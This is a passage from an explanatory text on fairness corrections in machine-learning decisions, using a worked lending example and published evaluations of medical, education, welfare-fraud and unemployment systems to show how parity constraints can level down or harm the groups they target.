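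Mittelstadt and colleagues use Adult to demonstrate what they call minimum rate constraints. These require every group to have at least a certain selection rate, precision or true positive rate, but the rates don't have to be equal. The method adjusts the predictor's output separately for each group, which changes the share of the group that gets a positive decision. With a minimum true positive rate, groups below the minimum get more positive decisions and the others need no change. Some of these extra decisions will be wrong, especially in data like Adult where most people have the negative label.

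### A minimum for the lender

The lender could require a true positive rate of at least 65% in each group, which means refusing no more than 35% of good borrowers. Group A already meets this minimum, so its decisions stay the same. In group B, the lender has to approve another 60 good borrowers. This requires the same lottery in group B as the equalised-odds correction, so the lender also approves another 335 people who will default.

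| | Original lender | Equalised odds | 65% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, group A | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| True positive rate, group B | 60% | 65% | 65% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 20 points | 0 | 15 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 15.7 points | 0 | 3.75 points |
| Good borrowers with a loan | 2,640 | 2,340 | 2,700 |
| Defaulters with a loan | 440 | 715 | 775 |
| All loans | 3,080 | 3,055 | 3,475 |
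| Lender's profit | 1,320 | 195 | 375 |

The two corrections treat group B identically and differ only in group A, where equalised odds takes away 420 loans, 360 of them from people who would repay. This part of the equalised-odds correction is levelling down, because it takes loans from group A without giving any to group B. It also costs the lender 180 in profit, and the only applicants who might benefit are the 60 people in group A who would have defaulted.

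The minimum also has a weakness, because it closes only a quarter of the gap in true positive rates. Good borrowers in group B are still 15 percentage points less likely to get a loan.

### Four ways to rank the lenders

Which lender is best depends on the principle used to judge them. The table measures how well off each group is by the chance that a good borrower in that group gets a loan.

| Principle | Ranking | Reason |
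|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equalised odds, then the minimum, then the original | The gaps are 0, 15 and 20 points |
| Priority to the worst off | The minimum first; the order of the other two depends on the weight given to group B | Group B does equally well under both corrections, but equalised odds also harms group A |
| Sufficiency, if 65% is enough | The two corrections tie, and the original fails | Group B's rate is only 60% under the original lender |
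| Total welfare | The minimum, then the original, then equalised odds | 2,700, 2,640 and 2,340 good borrowers get loans |

Of these principles, only equality ranks equalised odds first without a tie. A strict version of priority, which counts only the worst-off group, would rank the two corrections equally. The Priority View ranks one above the other because it gives some weight to everyone's benefits. It would rank equalised odds above the original lender only if it gave group B's good borrowers the sixfold weight calculated earlier.

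The ranking for total welfare changes if the lender's profit also counts. The minimum adds 60 good borrowers but cuts profit by 945, so the original lender ranks first unless those 60 loans are worth far more to the borrowers than to the lender.

A deeper problem is that the table compares groups, whereas theories of distributive justice are usually about individuals. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, show how a group average can mislead someone who cares about sufficiency. Suppose everybody needs 5 units of food to survive. In one group of 100, 95 people have 4.9 units and five have 20. The average is about 5.7, above the threshold, but 95 people are starving. In a second group of 100, 95 people have 5.1 units and five have none. The average is about 4.8, below the threshold, but only five people are starving.

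Hertweck and colleagues recommend two separate tests. For sufficiency, the first is how many individuals have enough, and the second is whether those who fall short are concentrated in one group. If having enough means getting a loan you can repay, the minimum does best on the first test, since 75% of all good borrowers get a loan, compared with 73% under the original lender and 65% under equalised odds. Equalised odds does best on the second, because it refuses good borrowers equally often in both groups. How to weigh the two tests is a moral question.

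### Equal standing and trust

Defenders of parity can reply that a gap causes harm that counting loans doesn't measure. Parfit acknowledges that inequality can cause conflict, damage people's self-respect and put some people in the power of others. Someone who opposes inequality because of these effects doesn't have to think it is bad in itself, so the objection doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply when the worse-off gain from other people's losses, as they might if the borrowers were competing shopkeepers.

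Mittelstadt and colleagues consider several justifications of this kind. Levelling down might express people's equal standing, weaken an entrenched advantage or encourage civil action. For example, good borrowers in group A who lost their loans would have a reason to press the lender for better data, which could eventually help group B too. But Mittelstadt and colleagues find that researchers who develop fairness corrections don't do the measurement and analysis needed to show that these benefits occur.

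Equal treatment might make group B trust the lender more, so that more people apply. Under either correction, a good borrower in group B has a 65% chance of a loan, so equalised odds would have to attract 554 more good borrowers from group B than the minimum correction does to make up for the 360 good borrowers it turns away in group A. This is possible because some good borrowers never apply, expecting a refusal, but the lender would need evidence that parity itself brought in the extra applicants.

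Parity is easier to defend when a public body hands out something that everyone has an equal claim to. Parfit notes that people might reasonably suspect favouritism if officials gave out unequal shares of publicly owned goods that they could easily divide equally. A court that wrongly detained members of one race more often might similarly lose public trust, even if reducing the gap made no one safer or freer.

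Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, conclude that knowing why groups differ doesn't settle whether to enforce demographic parity. They give two counterexamples to the idea that we should enforce it exactly when the differences come from unjust social conditions or measurement errors. In the lending example, showing that group B's lower repayment rate is unjust would be a reason to help group B, but it wouldn't follow that 360 good borrowers in group A should lose their loans.

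### When the number of places is fixed

The 65% minimum avoids cutting loans to group A only because the lender makes 395 more loans. A university with a fixed number of places, or a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, can't add more in this way. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) points out that even banks can lend only a limited amount in a given period. Once all the places are in use, giving more to one group means giving fewer to another.

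Suppose the lender can make only 3,080 loans, the number it makes now. To reach a true positive rate of 65% in group B, it must move 395 loans there from group A. About 339 good borrowers in group A would lose their loans so that 60 in group B could get one. Group A's true positive rate would fall to about 66%, and almost all of the difference between the minimum and equalised odds would disappear.

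Goethals and colleagues prove that when the number of places is fixed, helping the worst-off group as much as possible makes all groups do equally well on the chosen measure. The proof assumes that a group does better on that measure whenever it gets more places, which is normally the case for the true positive rate. As long as one group is doing better than another, the decision-maker can help the worst-off group by moving some places to it.

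For the lender, that point is a true positive rate of about 65.2% in both groups. The equalised-odds correction comes close to it, but makes 25 fewer loans than the lender can afford. Goethals and colleagues still count leaving places unused on purpose as levelling down, because somebody could have had them.

They also measured how much precision fell when places were moved between groups in six datasets, keeping the number of positive decisions fixed. Averaged over every selection rate from 1% to 100%, equal opportunity reduced precision on Adult by 0.9 percentage points and demographic parity by 2.5 points. The largest average loss from equal opportunity was 1.4 points, on COMPAS. But the loss depended heavily on how many places there were. It was lower when the disadvantaged group was small, and higher when that group's data were noisier.

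The lender would lose much more. Moving enough loans to equalise its true positive rates would lower its overall precision from 85.7% to 76.2%. No applicants in group B have borderline scores, so each loan moved would go from someone with an 85.7% chance of repaying to someone with a 15.2% chance.

Goethals and colleagues note that giving extra resources to the disadvantaged group is often politically easier than taking places away from others. The lender's 65% minimum adds loans in this way, but someone has to pay for them.

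### Choosing the minimum

Nothing in the mathematics makes 65% the right minimum. A minimum of 60% would require no change, and one of 67% would eliminate the lender's profit. Goethals and colleagues ask why we shouldn't approve everyone if refusals are harmful. Resources are limited, and approvals can be harmful too. A borrower who defaults may go bankrupt, and an unnecessary medical test can be alarming or even dangerous. They suggest that the people involved agree on a minimum for each group, the way doctors already agree on an acceptable detection rate for a screening test.

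Hertweck and colleagues argue that a minimum also needs a moral defence, because choosing one implies that differences above it don't matter. If 65% is enough, it makes no difference that group A has 80%. Someone who sees those 15 points as a sign of injustice should still ask for equality. They add that a test requiring the same share of each group to have enough can itself lead to levelling down, because a decision-maker can pass it by reducing the share in every group.

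A minimum rate doesn't rule out levelling down either. The equalised-odds correction meets the 65% minimum, even though it makes good borrowers in group A worse off. A minimum for precision could be worse still. No applicant has more than an 85.7% chance of repaying, so under a 90% minimum, a lender could comply only by lending to nobody.

Preventing levelling down requires a further condition. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal expected benefits, provided that no group is worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. This may be very expensive. If we again measure benefit by a good borrower's chance of a loan, the lender would have to raise group B's rate to 80% and would lose 2,460 overall.

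*OxonFair* offers a less demanding option, which combines a minimum or a parity condition with a rule against levelling down. In one example, the toolkit requires a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group on Fitzpatrick-17k, a dataset of skin-condition images. But other rates can still fall when one is protected. The lender's 65% minimum, for example, raises group B's true positive rate but lowers its precision.

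### The baseline and the cost of errors

Whether a correction makes someone worse off depends on what it replaces. The right baseline is the system the lender would otherwise use, which may not be its current one. Compared with the lender's original system, the 65% minimum gives loans to 60 more good borrowers in group B. But if the lender would otherwise have started using the rent records described earlier, group B's true positive rate would have risen to 80%. Compared with that system, the minimum gives loans to 180 fewer good borrowers in group B and 275 more defaulters.

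The baseline can also be unjust. If the lender's clerks had been too lenient with group A, a rule that no group may lose anything would protect that advantage. The evaluator would then have to defend a different baseline, such as the decisions the lender would have made by applying the same standard to everyone.

Publishing each group's rates before and after a correction shows whether a gap closed because one group's rates improved or because the other's got worse. The evaluator still needs to know how much each error harms the person it affects. The lender's loss on a default isn't a good guide, because a default may harm the borrower much more or much less than it harms the lender.

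Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower. The minimum gives group B 60 more repaid loans and 335 more defaults, so group B as a whole is worse off if a default harms the borrower by more than about 0.18. If that harm is 1, the average benefit per applicant is as follows.

| | Original lender | Equalised odds | 65% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Group B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
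| Gap | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Both corrections now leave group B worse off than before, although both raised its true positive rate. The original lender ranks first on total welfare and on priority to the worst-off group. Equalised odds still has the smallest gap, but only narrowly, and it achieves this by making both groups worse off. The minimum, which was meant to level group B up, produces the largest gap of the three.

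## What evaluations of fairness interventions have found

Researchers have tested fairness corrections on stored records and in live use, and have simulated their later effects on people. In several cases, improving the fairness score did not help the people concerned, or left some of them worse off.

### Corrections judged by several measures

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested two corrections to models that predict 16 medical problems, including diabetes, sepsis and death in hospital. They used only simulated patients, generating three populations of 12,000 for each problem, for a total of 48 runs. They built disparities into the data and left insurance status out of the models, but error rates still differed between insurance groups because other features were related to insurance.

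The first correction, Platt scaling, recalibrates each group's predicted risks to match how often its members have the condition. The second then searches for a separate threshold for each group that narrows the equalised-odds gap while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. The gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger, between the two insurance groups that are furthest apart.

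| | No correction | Recalibration | Recalibration and new thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average equalised-odds gap | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.224 |
| Runs in which the gap narrowed | – | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Average calibration error | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

The new thresholds narrowed the gap by 0.285 on average (95% confidence interval 0.252 to 0.313). Recalibration had an average effect close to zero, but the effect varied widely between runs. It narrowed the gap in 19 runs, widened it in 28 and left it unchanged in one, so a hospital that recalibrated its model could end up with a smaller or a larger gap.

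The better correction depends on how doctors use the score. Roy and colleagues argue that for sepsis alerts the worst error is a missed case, so groups should have equal true positive rates. A prediction of death in hospital may influence a family's discussion of treatment, so calibration matters more because the predicted risk has to be right.

The result is strong evidence that threshold optimisation does what its designers intend, at least on data like these. It doesn't show that patients would benefit, since levelling down could also have narrowed the gap. The audit's fairness measures compare only groups, so they miss cases where separate thresholds treat patients with the same score differently. Small and colleagues' credit-score experiments examined both group and individual fairness, but compared individuals only within groups.

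Li and colleagues found sharper disagreements between measures on real datasets. The table shows four of their results for predicting high incomes in the Adult data, with people grouped by sex. The false positive gaps are calculated from their published averages.

| | Demographic parity gap | True positive gap | False positive gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.1 points | 9.6 points | 7.6 points | 84.9% |
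| Adversarial training | 4.8 points | 21.8 points | 1.6 points | 84.1% |
| Reject option | 3.6 points | 15.7 points | 7.9 points | 77.6% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 10.5 points | 3.7 points | 1.5 points | 82.6% |

Adversarial training penalises a predictor if a second model can work out people's sex from its predictions. On Adult, it removed most of the demographic parity gap but more than doubled the true positive gap. The reject-option method changes uncertain predictions near the threshold in favour of the group the analyst considers disadvantaged. It also widened the true positive gap on Adult, but on COMPAS, with race as the group, it cut that gap from 23.6 points to 4.1. A good result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

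The study also tested eight methods that use a language model as the predictor. Most of them put 16 labelled examples in the prompt and try to reduce bias by choosing or relabelling them. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gap in true positive rates between races on COMPAS was 49.1 points, compared with 9.5 points for the eight conventional corrections. On Adult, with sex as the group, the averages were much closer, at 10.3 and 9.3 points. Conventional methods also did better overall on Adult when Li and colleagues tried stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those two models date from 2025, so the comparison may have changed since.

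Fairness measures can rank two systems differently when one is more accurate for every group. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, compared five face-recognition algorithms using published results. On white faces, one algorithm had a true positive rate of 76.7% for women and 86.2% for men. Another had rates of 95.8% and 98.8%. The second has the smaller gap, 3 points instead of nearly 10. But women's error rate is 3.5 times men's with the second algorithm and 1.7 times with the first, so the first looks fairer by ratio. A buyer who chose by ratio would get a system that fails to recognise 23% of the women instead of 4%.

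### Small groups

A measured gap is an estimate, and small samples make it unreliable. Suppose an auditor checks 40 randomly chosen applicants from each of the lender's groups, of whom about 24 in group A and 12 in group B would repay. Group A's true positive rate is actually 20 points higher than group B's, but the auditor could easily measure anything from a 12-point gap in group B's favour to a 52-point gap in group A's.

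Reporting the size of a gap without its direction adds a further bias, because chance differences always count as unfairness. If the lender's true approval rate for good borrowers were 70% in both groups, samples this small would still show an average gap of about 13 points.

Sampling noise may explain part of another result in Li and colleagues' study. Earlier researchers had often tested language models on samples with equal numbers from each combination of group and outcome. When Li and colleagues switched to random samples of 512 people from Adult, the average true positive gap rose by about 50%. They attribute the difference to the imbalance in real data. But fewer than 4% of the people in Adult are women who earn over $50,000, so a random sample of 512 contains about 19 of them, compared with 128 in a balanced sample. With so few, chance alone would make the measured gap larger on average.

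Roy and colleagues calculated that a test would detect a true equalised-odds gap of 5 points only 9% of the time with 500 patients in each group, and 73% of the time with 8,000. Half the groups in their audit had about 300 test patients or fewer.

The number of people who have the condition matters even more, because the true positive rate is calculated only from them. In the *KAISEN* audit, the gap between racial groups averaged 27 points and was statistically significant for 11 of the 16 medical problems. The gap between people with and without secure access to food averaged only 19 points but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the condition, while the smaller food-security group had 123.

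A result that isn't significant may therefore mean only that the audit was too small. The 11-point gap between age groups was never significant, but the audit could not reliably detect an age gap smaller than 33 points. For combinations of race and insurance, the smallest reliably detectable gap was 102 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gap of 100. Roy and colleagues recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap alongside the measured one.

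### A college's early-warning system

Colleges often buy early-warning systems from companies that don't let them inspect or change the model, so the colleges can correct only its output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections using 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a similar model and treated it as closed to inspection. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had kept out of training.

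The positive outcome here is success, which means finishing the programme of study on time. Advisers contact students the system predicts will fail, so a false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. A false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time and may feel stigmatised.

One correction, Modification with Bias Scores, reverses selected predictions to meet a fairness target. The researchers set the target as a maximum gap of 5 points in true positive rates between genders.

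| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| False positive rate (struggling students missed) | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |
| Students flagged for support | 12.2% | 3.7% | 23.0% | 8.6% |

The true positive gap between women and men almost disappeared and the false positive gap fell from 15.5 points to 10.3, so the correction brought the two groups closer to equalised odds. But it did so mainly by predicting success for nearly everybody. Based on the published rates, the system had missed about 5,200 of roughly 11,000 struggling women and men before the correction, and missed about 8,600 after it. About 1,500 successful students avoided an unnecessary flag, but if the support works, that benefit is much smaller than the harm to the additional struggling students who were missed. McConvey and colleagues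 use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve dashboard figures without improving outcomes for students.

Two other corrections treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, whether or not it was. International students were the smaller group at this college, so both methods favoured them by predicting success for them more often. The table includes a third method, group-balanced thresholds, which predicts success for about half of each group.

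| | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 75.6% | 91.6% | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 43.8% | 77.3% |
| Group-balanced thresholds | 47.0% | 43.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% |

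The model already predicted success more often for international students, and both the reject option and bias mitigation widened that difference. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all of them for international students. It adapts a method designed to reduce individual and group bias together, but here it made the college less likely to notice international students who were struggling.

McConvey and colleagues then changed the assumption so that both methods favoured the group with fewer predictions of success. The reject option now narrowed the gap in those predictions from 16.1 points to 8.6, but it missed 49.9% of struggling domestic students instead of 43.8%. Bias mitigation changed no predictions.

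Neither version of the assumption accounts for the fact that a struggling student who is predicted to succeed loses the chance of help. The original model already missed a larger share of struggling international students than domestic ones, so international students were arguably disadvantaged. But correcting this would mean predicting success for fewer of them, not more.

Group-balanced thresholds miss far fewer struggling students in both groups, but they flag about half the college's students. McConvey and colleagues estimate that if 15 advisers shared 3,000 new students, each would have about 100 to contact in the first weeks of term. The thresholds also narrowed the demographic parity gap but widened the gap in true positive rates from 6 percentage points to about 13.

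The college placed non-binary students and those with no recorded gender in a single category, with 42 students in the test data. The published rates imply that only 18 of them succeeded, and that the original model correctly predicted success for 12 of those 18. Three of the corrections raised the group's true positive rate from 66.7% to 72.2%, a difference of one student. The original rate is well below the rates for women and men, and the gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but these figures are not enough to tell whether a correction reduced it. This group may have caused the large number of changes made by Modification with Bias Scores, since women and men were already within the 5-point limit.

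These results show how the corrections move errors between students in one model similar to the vendor's, and the vendor's system might give different figures. The college also had no record of which students had received support, so the study couldn't show whether being flagged helped anyone finish.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested a correction on real welfare applicants. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more applications with errors. It published much of its work and ran further analyses for journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the journalists' account.

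The model used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and age. The table shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Here a positive prediction means that the application needs investigation.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
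| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the second row, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The third row is the false positive rate, which equalised odds uses. The two differ because the false positive share also depends on how many people in each group needed no investigation. Passing the city's test therefore would not have satisfied equalised odds. If the city had reduced the share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, their false positive rate would still have been about 34%, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants.

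The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the opposite among cases that had not warranted investigation. Before the correction, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Afterwards, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

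Other measures got worse. The gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. The impossibility theorems rule out closing all the gaps at once when base rates differ, but they don't prevent a better model from narrowing several of them. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the result when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

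The live pilot ran from June to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model's bias had reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In internal tests it had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more people than they did and was no better at finding applications with problems. The city stopped the pilot that November.

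Nobody has established why the bias reversed. More than half the training cases had warranted investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this mismatch made the threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the new direction of the bias. Chance may have contributed, because if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 12.2% of women, a gap that could easily arise by luck in a sample of 1,600.

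Monitoring a system after launch can reveal such reversals, but only with enough cases. Roy and colleagues tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the equalised-odds gap between insurance groups widens. It detected 40 of 48 simulated changes, but it first needed data on 9,600 patients to establish a baseline. That is six times as many people as applied during Amsterdam's pilot. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of simulated populations, so a monitor setting that works well in one place may not work in another.

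The equal shares in testing didn't make the pilot fairer or spare people investigations. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city went back to its earlier process after spending about €500,000 on the model, plus €35,000 on consultants. That process was also unfair, since the city's own test had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### After the decision

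A correction can also change people's prospects later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and co-authors, was an early paper on this effect. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) cites it as showing that fairness constraints can, under some conditions, harm the disadvantaged group they are meant to protect.

The lender's equalised-odds lottery shows how this could happen. Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 100. Under the lender's original policy, 720 people in group B repay and 120 default, so the average score across the group's 4,000 applicants rises by 6 points. Under the lottery, 780 repay and 455 default, and the average falls by 1.6 points. Group B gets more loans this year, but its lower average score may make it harder to borrow next year.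 Using the rent records instead would raise the average by 7.5 points.

Zezulka and Genin also report a proof by Mishler and Dalmasso that a predictor which satisfies equalised odds on its training data will violate it after deployment, because the decisions it informs change people's outcomes. The jobcentre described earlier had this problem when its course worked better for one group. Individual fairness is less vulnerable, since a predictor that treats similar people similarly will keep doing so as long as the similarity metric stays the same. But Zezulka and Genin point out that this does not show whether the policy reduces inequality between groups.

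They therefore measured inequality in the outcome itself, using a simulation based on people registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated how each of six programmes, such as vocational training and language courses, would affect each person's chance of long-term unemployment (12 months without work). They then simulated different ways of allocating places to 32,148 people.

The policy shown below, modelled on practice in Flanders, gives places first to the people with the highest predicted risk. Each person goes to whichever programme with places left has the greatest estimated benefit for them.

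| Share who become long-term unemployed | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy in 2003 | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Risk scores without a fairness constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Risk scores with equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| No constraint, five times as many places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
| Equal opportunity, five times as many places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

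Making the predictions fairer by the standard of equal opportunity widened the gender gap in unemployment. Women faced a higher risk of long-term unemployment, and the unconstrained scores reflected this. Those scores also identified a larger share of the women who would become long-term unemployed than of the men who would, which violates equal opportunity. The constraint corrected this by lowering women's scores relative to men's, so fewer women got places in effective programmes.

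Women still did better than under the actual policy, so the constraint harmed them only compared with using unconstrained scores. Zezulka and Genin conclude that fairness constraints also make it harder to reduce unemployment overall. For equal opportunity, however, the figures in the table imply an overall rate of about 38.6% with or without the constraint, so its main effect was to move some of the benefit from women to men.

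The simulation makes the strong assumptions that the records capture everything that affected both which programme people entered and whether they found work, and that the programmes would work just as well with five times as many places. Zezulka and Genin tested equal opportunity and demographic parity, but not full equalised odds or individual fairness. Their results show that a fairness constraint can work against a programme's aim, but not that it usually will.

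The choice of programme affected long-term unemployment more than the equal-opportunity constraint did. With the existing number of places, sending people to the most suitable programme available instead of a random one lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 percentage points. The constraint changed the rate for each sex by no more than about half a point. On average, vocational training and computer courses cut the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points, while job-search programmes, by far the most common kind, raised it by 2 to 3 points. Equal access to job-search programmes would therefore probably not have helped women or men.
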